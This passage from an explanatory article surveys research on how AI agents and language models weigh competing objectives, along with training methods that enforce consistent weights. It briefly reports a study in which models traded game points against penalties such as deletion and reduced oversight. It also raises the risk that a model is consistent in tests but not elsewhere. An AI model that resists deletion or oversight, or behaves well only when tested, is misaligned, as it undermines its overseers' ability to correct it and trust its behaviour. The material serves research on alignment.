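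A response counted as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially with severity, either gradually or in one clean switch. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%) qualified, one with a gradual change and four with a clean switch. The paper's introduction gives 8.3%, the share of clean switches alone, and mentions seven models in places, although the results cover eight.

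Most of the other combinations are not evidence of inconsistent weights. The models showed no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations, and in many of these they hardly varied their choices. An agent that gives enough weight to points will always pick 3, and the models had instructions to maximise points. Claude 4.1 Opus behaved the same way at every level of severity for four of the six consequences. Indifference to its own fate or obedience to instructions may explain this, and neither is incoherent.

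Mikaelson and colleagues also treat gradual change as stronger evidence of coherence than a clean switch, but an agent with fixed weights and no noise should switch cleanly, accepting a penalty until it outweighs the extra points and refusing it from then on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this when the penalty was deletion, switching between levels 4 and 5. In a logistic model, a gradual change means the coefficients are small.

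Refusing a mild penalty but accepting a more severe one would be harder to defend. Mikaelson and colleagues classed 45.8% of the combinations as unstable, and some of these may include such reversals. But under their strict definition, even a small reversal between neighbouring levels can prevent a pattern from counting as gradual or as a clean switch. When a model is equally likely to pick 3 or not, chance typically shifts its share of 3s by about 7 percentage points in a set of 50 runs. A model with fixed weights on its goals but noisy answers could therefore easily be classed as unstable.

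The different consequences are different objectives, so a model that cares a lot about deletion and not at all about oversight isn't contradicting itself. To find a contradiction, the researchers would have to offer the same trade between points and deletion in two versions of the game that differ only in some trivial way. They did vary one detail by telling the models that it was the final round, but that matters to a player who wants to survive to score more points later.

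### Repeating one trade-off in similar contexts

Most of these experiments change the options within one context, but a test for multi-objective incoherence has to present the same trade-off in several contexts whose differences nobody thinks matter. The shopping experiment that swapped the order of two preferences came close, but the model may have looked at different products each time. Freedman and Toni's four versions of each problem came closer, because the model always saw both options in full.

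A direct test would need many runs. Suppose a model's coefficients on two objectives are 0.6 and 0.3 in one context and 0.6 and 0.9 in another. Given a choice between one more point of the first objective and one more point of the second, it would choose the point of the first objective 57% of the time in one context and 43% in the other. A tester would need about 175 runs in each context for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. To estimate the two trade-off rates, she would then need pairs of options with other amounts of each objective. She should also vary the order of the options within each context, so that a preference for the option listed first isn't mistaken for a change in weights.

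Results might differ when a model reasons at length before answering. Buchanan and Foster deliberately measured what a model prefers before it has reasoned about the choice, so an owner can learn little from their results about a model that writes out a long comparison first. According to Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility in language models, but far fewer in models that did more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger allowance for reasoning made errors slightly more consistent, but that when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its errors were less consistent. Long reasoning may help a model weigh its objectives, or it may be a sign that the model has difficulty weighing them.

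The stakes in these experiments were also hypothetical. No investor received the portfolios, no patient took the drugs, and nobody deleted a model for picking 3. A model that treats the question as a puzzle may choose differently when it is spending a customer's money. None of these experiments on choices between goals tested a model released after June 2026, so they can't show whether newer models behave differently.

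## Ways to enforce consistent weighting

Designers sometimes cause inconsistent weighting through the way they scale rewards. Rewards often come in different units, and one with large numbers can outweigh the rest. A common remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation and add the results with equal weights. But if the designer measures the standard deviation separately in each context, the weights on the original rewards change from one context to the next.

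Suppose the delivery robot's safety scores have a spread of 2 in the morning and 1 in the afternoon, while its speed scores have a spread of 1 in the morning and 2 in the afternoon. After scaling, a point of safety counts for ½ in the morning and a point of speed counts for 1. In the afternoon, safety counts for 1 and speed for ½. The robot will give up to 2 points of safety for a point of speed in the morning, but only up to half a point in the afternoon, so its trade-off rate changes fourfold. If it gives up 1.5 points of safety for 1 of speed in the morning, then 1.5 points of speed for 1 of safety in the afternoon, it ends the day half a point worse off on both.

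This can happen when developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. If the designer adds up the rewards for the different objectives before this step, their relative weights stay the same, and only each prompt's influence on training changes. If the designer instead divides each objective's reward by its own spread before adding, the relative weights differ from prompt to prompt. They also drift during training, because when the answers become more alike on one objective, its spread shrinks and its weight grows.

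The designer can avoid this by measuring each objective's spread once, across all contexts. If mornings and afternoons are equally common and have the same average scores, safety and speed both have an overall spread of about 1.6, so equal weights stay equal all day. Scaling within each context makes sense only if a point means different things in different contexts, for instance if one examiner uses the whole scale and another uses only the middle.

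### Fixed weights in common units

The most direct remedy is to measure each objective in the same way everywhere, choose one weight for each, and have the agent always pick the option with the highest weighted sum. Measuring the objectives consistently is most of the work. If the robot's safety score counts near misses on one street and only collisions on another, the same weights will produce different amounts of actual safety on the two streets.

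Someone also has to choose the weights, and their effect on behaviour is hard to predict. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, point out that a user who thinks helpfulness matters three times as much as harmlessness may not like what a language model does with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In one of their examples, a model with two rewards had to say whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Its answer with equal weights was almost the same as when one of the rewards had all the weight, but with weights of about 0.7 and 0.3 its answer was unlike those it gave when either reward had all the weight. It is therefore safer to compare the behaviour that several sets of weights produce before choosing one.

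### One price for a scarce resource

When several decisions draw on the same limited resource, the right weight depends on how much of the resource there is. The *Lagrange multiplier method* finds it by trial and error. Every decision-maker uses the same price λ for a unit of the resource, and after each round, someone adds up the total use and adjusts the price:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (total use − budget),

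where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The price rises when total use is over budget and falls when it is under.

Take the editor with 100 minutes to check two reports, who catches 4√t errors in the first or 3√t in the second in t minutes. At a price of λ errors per minute, it is worth spending 4/λ² minutes on the first report and 2.25/λ² on the second. Starting from a price of 0.2, with η at 0.001, the method gives:

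| Round | Price | Minutes on the first report | Minutes on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 156.3 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 60.9 | 34.3 | 95.2 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 63.3 | 35.6 | 98.9 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 63.8 | 35.9 | 99.8 |

The weight on time settles at 0.25 and the split at 64 and 36 minutes, which is the best possible split. Two editors with one report each could find this weight together if someone tracked their total time. With separate quotas and weights, they would usually catch fewer errors, just as the robot loses speed when each job has its own safety floor.

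The method needs several rounds, and decisions in different rounds use different weights until the price settles. In this example, if the step size η is above 0.0025, the price overshoots 0.25 by more each time and never settles.

A weight can also fail to pick out a single plan. Suppose the robot needs 12 points of safety a day from its two jobs with straight frontiers, x + y = 10 and x + 2y = 10, where x is safety and y is speed. The weight on safety is now the amount of speed the robot will give up for a point of safety, and this weight rises when total safety falls short of 12. Just below a weight of 1, the robot chooses full speed on the first job and full safety on the second, for a total of (10, 10). Just above 1, it chooses full safety on both, for a total of (20, 0), so no weight makes it aim for exactly 12.

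The price instead moves back and forth across 1, and the robot follows the first plan on about four days in five. Its average is (12, 8), the most speed it can have with 12 points of safety, but it misses the safety target on most days. If the owner needs 12 points of safety every day, he has to set the price at 1 and tell the robot to choose (2, 8) on the first job.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

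An owner may want to change the weights occasionally without training a new agent. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, trained a simulated household robot to allow this. The robot had to find objects in a house. They suggest putting all the weight on time when the robot must hurry, and 0.7 on safety, 0.3 on exploring the house and 0 on time when it must avoid waking a child.

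At the start of each training run, Hwang and colleagues' program drew random weights, summing to 1, for the robot's objectives. The robot received these weights as an input along with its camera images, and its reward throughout the run was the weighted sum of its objectives. Over many runs, it learned to behave differently for different weights. After training, the researchers froze the robot's network, so a user could change its priorities only by changing the objective weights.

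Giving the robot its weights as an input lets the owner see them and keep them fixed, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot follows them equally well in every situation. Training optimizes average performance over all weights and situations, so a robot told to give safety a weight of 0.5 could behave as if the weight were 0.6 in kitchens and 0.4 in bedrooms. The owner still has to test the robot's choices.

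Inconsistency can also return before the weights reach the robot. Hwang and colleagues offered three ways to infer what a user wants: from demonstrations, from comparisons between recorded runs, and from plain-language instructions, which ChatGPT turned into weights. The comparisons worked best. If two wordings of the same request lead to different weights, the robot will behave inconsistently even if it follows the weights exactly.

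### Small sets of policies

Training one network for all weights is not the only option. Kim and colleagues instead look for a few separate policies, at least one of which is nearly optimal for any weights a user might have. Their method, PALM, has three stages:

1. It lays out a grid of possible weights, with more points where a weight is small, since a change from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles an objective's influence.
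2. It trains a policy for one point on the grid at a time, and skips any point where it can prove that an existing policy is good enough.
3. It removes policies that the others make redundant.

The proof in the second stage relies on the best achievable score being a convex function of the weights, so its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Suppose the robot's designer doesn't yet know its routes and trains it first with all the weight on speed, then with all the weight on safety. This finds C (0, 10) and A (10, 0), which each score 10 under the weights used to find them. With equal weights, the best score could therefore be as high as 10, but A and C score only 5, so the designer trains a policy with those weights and finds B (7, 7).

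At a safety weight of 0.3, the straight line now gives a limit of 8.2, and B scores 7, which is 85% of that. This is the worst case, so a designer who can accept a 15% loss can stop without knowing whether other routes are on the frontier. Here A, B and C are the only ones, so nothing is lost.

Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of policies, which grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but in practice they needed far fewer. In a test with four rewards and a grid of 14,911 points, PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five. With two rewards on a mathematics task, it saved much less, training 6 to 13 policies for a grid of 13 points.

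They also compared PALM with policies trained for evenly spaced or random weights. For the same number of policies, PALM's worst loss over a range of test weights was usually smaller. PALM had an advantage because it could train extra policies and discard some, while the other methods kept every policy they trained. But when they applied the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid, with a similar amount of training, the grid still generally did worse than PALM.

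Near-optimality also limits how much an agent can lose on every objective at once. Suppose a policy's weighted score is within 2 points of the best, under weights that sum to 1. An alternative that gained more than 2 points on every objective would raise the score by more than 2, so no such alternative exists, though the policy may still be slightly incoherent.

This protection disappears if different policies handle similar requests. A company might offer five versions of a model and use software to send each customer's question to one of them. If it sends similar questions from the same customer to different versions, the customer is in the same position as the owner of a robot that takes A in the morning and C in the afternoon. The software has to choose a version based on the customer's priorities and keep using it until those priorities change.

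### Repairing inconsistent judgements

People who can't state weights directly may find it easier to compare objectives two at a time. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, they say how many times as important one objective is as another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers often conflict. Suppose the robot's owner says safety is twice as important as speed, speed is four times as important as battery power, and safety and battery power are equally important. The first two answers imply that safety is eight times as important as battery power, which contradicts the third.

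*Logarithmic least squares* finds the weights that come closest to all the answers. If aᵢⱼ is the stated importance of criterion i relative to criterion j, it chooses the weights that minimise the sum over all pairs of

(ln aᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ))².

With logarithms, a judgement that is double what it should be counts as much as one that is half what it should be. With three criteria and no other conditions, the solution spreads the conflict equally across the three judgements. The owner's answers disagree by a factor of 8, so each changes by a factor of 2, the cube root of 8.

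| Comparison | Stated ratio | Ratio after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safety to speed | 2 | 1 |
| Speed to battery power | 4 | 2 |
| Safety to battery power | 1 | 2 |

The repaired weights are 0.4 for safety, 0.4 for speed and 0.2 for battery power. They are consistent, but they treat safety and speed as equal, and the owner said that safety mattered twice as much. If he is sure about that answer, he can require the weights to match it. Resolving the conflict then requires changing both of the other answers by a factor of about 2.8. The mathematics can't determine which answer was the mistake, so it is better to show him the conflict and ask.

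*Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models. Several copies of a model read documents on a topic such as family hotels and compared the criteria in pairs. The method averaged their answers and repaired inconsistencies using logarithmic least squares. A "leader" copy could set conditions, such as requiring safety to count at least three times as much as cost. Wu and colleagues warn that older repair methods often put numerical consistency first and risk distorting what the experts meant.

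They measured conflict with the *consistency ratio*, which is zero for consistent answers and should normally be below 0.1. For the robot's owner, it is more than 0.4. When a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made the comparisons without repair, 71% of its sets of answers passed. When several copies debated the criteria instead, none passed. With repair, all of them did. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, 89% passed without repair, and all passed with either repair or debate.

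The method is designed to make answers pass, so whether repair improved decisions matters more than whether the answers passed. On the hotel task, Wu and colleagues scored the resulting rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the top five hotels, the full method scored 0.993 and the version without repair scored 0.977. This gap of 0.016 may be due to chance, because the full method scored only 0.974 on the same task in the paper's main comparison.

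Repairing inconsistent answers doesn't help if the answers don't reflect anyone's priorities. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had models from the Qwen3.5 family play a patient, a physician or a hospital manager. The models chose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in average waiting time and the number of hours a minor injuries unit was open. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. Taking waiting times and opening hours into account predicted new choices better than order alone in only two of six combinations of model and role.

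Fitting weights to such choices can still produce a consistent set. Boresta and colleagues recommend checking the choices before fitting weights, then picking the option that does best under the least favourable plausible weights, to allow for the remaining uncertainty. In 15 of 22 comparisons across this study and a companion study on outpatient appointments, this led to a different decision than using the average weights.

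### Penalising inconsistency during training

Andrews proposes training models to be consistent without telling them what to value. The designer generates many budget problems, has the model divide each budget, and calculates the CCEI, an index that equals 1 when the choices satisfy GARP and falls as violations get worse. The designer then adds 1 minus the CCEI to the rest of the training objective as a penalty, which doesn't require anyone to label the right answers.

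As with the robot's choices of (10, 0) and (5, 2.5), the index can equal 1 despite a violation, making the penalty zero, if a bundle chosen on one occasion would have cost exactly the whole budget on another. Andrews fixes this by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. The prices at which a given bundle costs exactly the budget lie on a plane, and the chance that random prices land on that plane is zero. In any remaining violation, each bundle in the chain of comparisons costs less than the budget by some margin, so the contradiction remains after a small enough cut to the budgets and the index is below 1.

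This proof requires the model's choice in each problem to depend only on that problem's prices and budget. The designer should therefore ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier questions can't influence the answer. The model also has to spend its whole budget. Rounding prices to whole dollars could bring the ties back.

Andrews prefers the CCEI to measures of how much money a trader could extract from the model, because those measures can jump when a choice changes slightly. He also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and counting any inconsistency between the descriptions as a violation. This is the part of the proposal most relevant to multi-objective incoherence, because changes in wording should not affect the weights.

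But GARP allows an agent's weights to vary as long as some stable utility function explains its choices, so the penalty wouldn't stop a model from using the Nash bargaining rule on each job. If the objectives add up across contexts, a better penalty would be the total shortfall from the linear-programming test, calculated with the single set of weights that makes it smallest. That shortfall is zero only when one set of weights fits every choice.

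Andrews doesn't report training any model with the CCEI penalty. The closest evidence he cites is about probabilities. Betz and Richardson (2023) made small language models' probabilities more coherent by training the models on their own output. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast events accurately and found that its forecasts of related events also contradicted one another less, although they hadn't trained it for consistency.

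### Training on consistent examples

Another approach is to train a model on consistent choices. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) did this with Chronos-2, an Amazon model for forecasting time series. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each dividing a budget among three goods 50 times at random prices. They redrew any random choice that would have violated GARP. They trained the model on 40,000 of these shoppers and used the rest to check its progress.

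The model was then used to predict the choices of 154 real people in an investment experiment. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 of their choices. Even so, the extra training reduced the error in predicting a person's next choice by 31%, and by 17–18% when the model predicted 5, 10 or 15 choices ahead. Predictions over ten choices got worse for 33 of the 154.

This is evidence that consistent examples can improve forecasts, but the model was predicting other people's choices, not making its own. It's also unclear how much the consistency contributed, because the artificial shoppers always spent exactly their budget and faced widely varying prices, and the model may have benefited mainly from learning about budgets and prices. Training another copy on shoppers who also spent exactly their budget at widely varying prices, but often violated GARP, would help separate the two explanations.

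Aguiar and Kashaev see their method as complementary to Andrews's penalty, but they caution that the penalty may affect training in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it against the model's other goals. They also cite a 2022 study by Nitsch and colleagues, which found that a person's CCEI depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

Buchanan and Foster also trained a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give particular weights to risk and return. The training used the same kind of choice between two investment portfolios as their other tests. They trained one version with a target of 0.0001 for β, the rate at which the model trades return for lower risk, and another with a target of 0.0045. The first target makes a model almost indifferent to risk.

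For each training menu, they calculated how much better one portfolio was than the other under the target β and converted this into target odds of the model choosing it. They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its log odds and the target log odds. Suppose one portfolio returns 14% with a standard deviation of 45%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%. The riskier portfolio is worth 5.8 points more under the first target, so the model should almost always choose it. It is worth 1.9 points less under the second, so the model should usually choose the safer one.

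On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimated β was 0.000087 for the first model and 0.00456 for the second. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors from the estimate, which puts it outside the interval. The errors are too small to matter in practice. In the example above, the first model's error changes the comparison by about 0.02 points.

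Training had mixed effects on other measures of consistency. Both trained versions scored 0.99 for treating identical portfolios equally regardless of position, up from 0.84 before training. Another score measured whether the odds of choosing between two portfolios stayed the same when a clearly worse third one was added. Training lowered this score from 0.92 to 0.80 in the more risk-averse version but raised it to 0.95 in the other.

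That fall is misleading because the score depends on how decisive a model is. The original model barely responded to differences in value, so even a large change in how it compared two portfolios hardly affected its odds. After adjusting for this, training made both versions much more stable. Adding the third portfolio shifted the original model's comparison by the equivalent of roughly 4 percentage points of return, compared with about 0.6 points for the more risk-averse version and about 0.1 for the other. These figures are approximate because they come from average scores.

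Both versions were trained and tested only on choosing a portfolio by answering with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether such preferences persist when a model reasons at length or makes other economic decisions. A model that has learned to trade return against risk in this format may weigh them differently when it plans a company's inventory.

### Objections to enforcing consistency

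Making an agent consistent could make it worse. The robot that takes A and then C gets a total of (10, 10). A penalty for inconsistency would disappear whether the robot took B twice or C twice, but taking C twice totals (0, 20), and an owner who cares about safety would prefer the inconsistent robot to that. Andrews accepts that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals, and he presents the penalties only as a supplement to other training.

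The designer can reduce this risk by requiring that no objective's total falls. If an agent's choices on finite menus are incoherent and the agent can randomise, some plan meets this requirement and raises at least one total. Among such plans, the designer could choose the one that makes the smallest gain on any objective as large as possible. For the robot, that plan is to take B twice, which adds 4 points to each total. The requirement doesn't ensure that the agent's priorities are good.

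Consistency also makes bad priorities easier to discover. An owner who tests the inconsistent robot only in the morning will see it take the safe route every time and won't learn what it does in the afternoon. If the robot used the same weights all day, the owner could learn about its afternoon behavior from the morning test.

Enforcing consistent weighting may also remove sensitivity to context that the agent ought to have. Boresta and colleagues saw something like this when models played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime. At first, the ratings varied with the clinic's circumstances and with the models' roles. After three rounds of discussion, the ratings often varied less with the circumstances, and the differences between roles could disappear or reverse. Simply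 averaging the ratings kept the influence of each role.

The remedy is to penalise differences in weights only between contexts that someone has already judged to be alike. Two wordings of the same request should get the same weights, but a fragile parcel and a sturdy one need not. Enforcement therefore depends on judging correctly which contexts are alike. A designer who wrongly treats urgent medicine as an ordinary parcel will train the robot to ignore the urgency. Andrews also notes that the strictest axioms rule out some behaviour people might want, such as extra caution when probabilities are unknown, and that a designer can choose weaker axioms.

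Finally, an agent may be consistent in tests and inconsistent elsewhere. Budget problems with explicit prices are easy to recognise, so a model could learn to answer them perfectly and still buy a different laptop when a customer lists the same wishes in a different order. Varying the wording in training should help, and so should keeping entire kinds of task out of training and using them only in the final test, since new examples of a familiar task can't reveal this problem.

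If the objectives can be measured, it may be safer to keep the weights outside the model. In a shopping assistant, a language model could score each laptop on lightness and battery life, and ordinary software could then combine the scores using the customer's weights and pick the laptop that does best. The order in which the customer lists their wishes could then affect the choice only by changing the scores or the list of laptops. The company can check for both by reversing the order and comparing the results.
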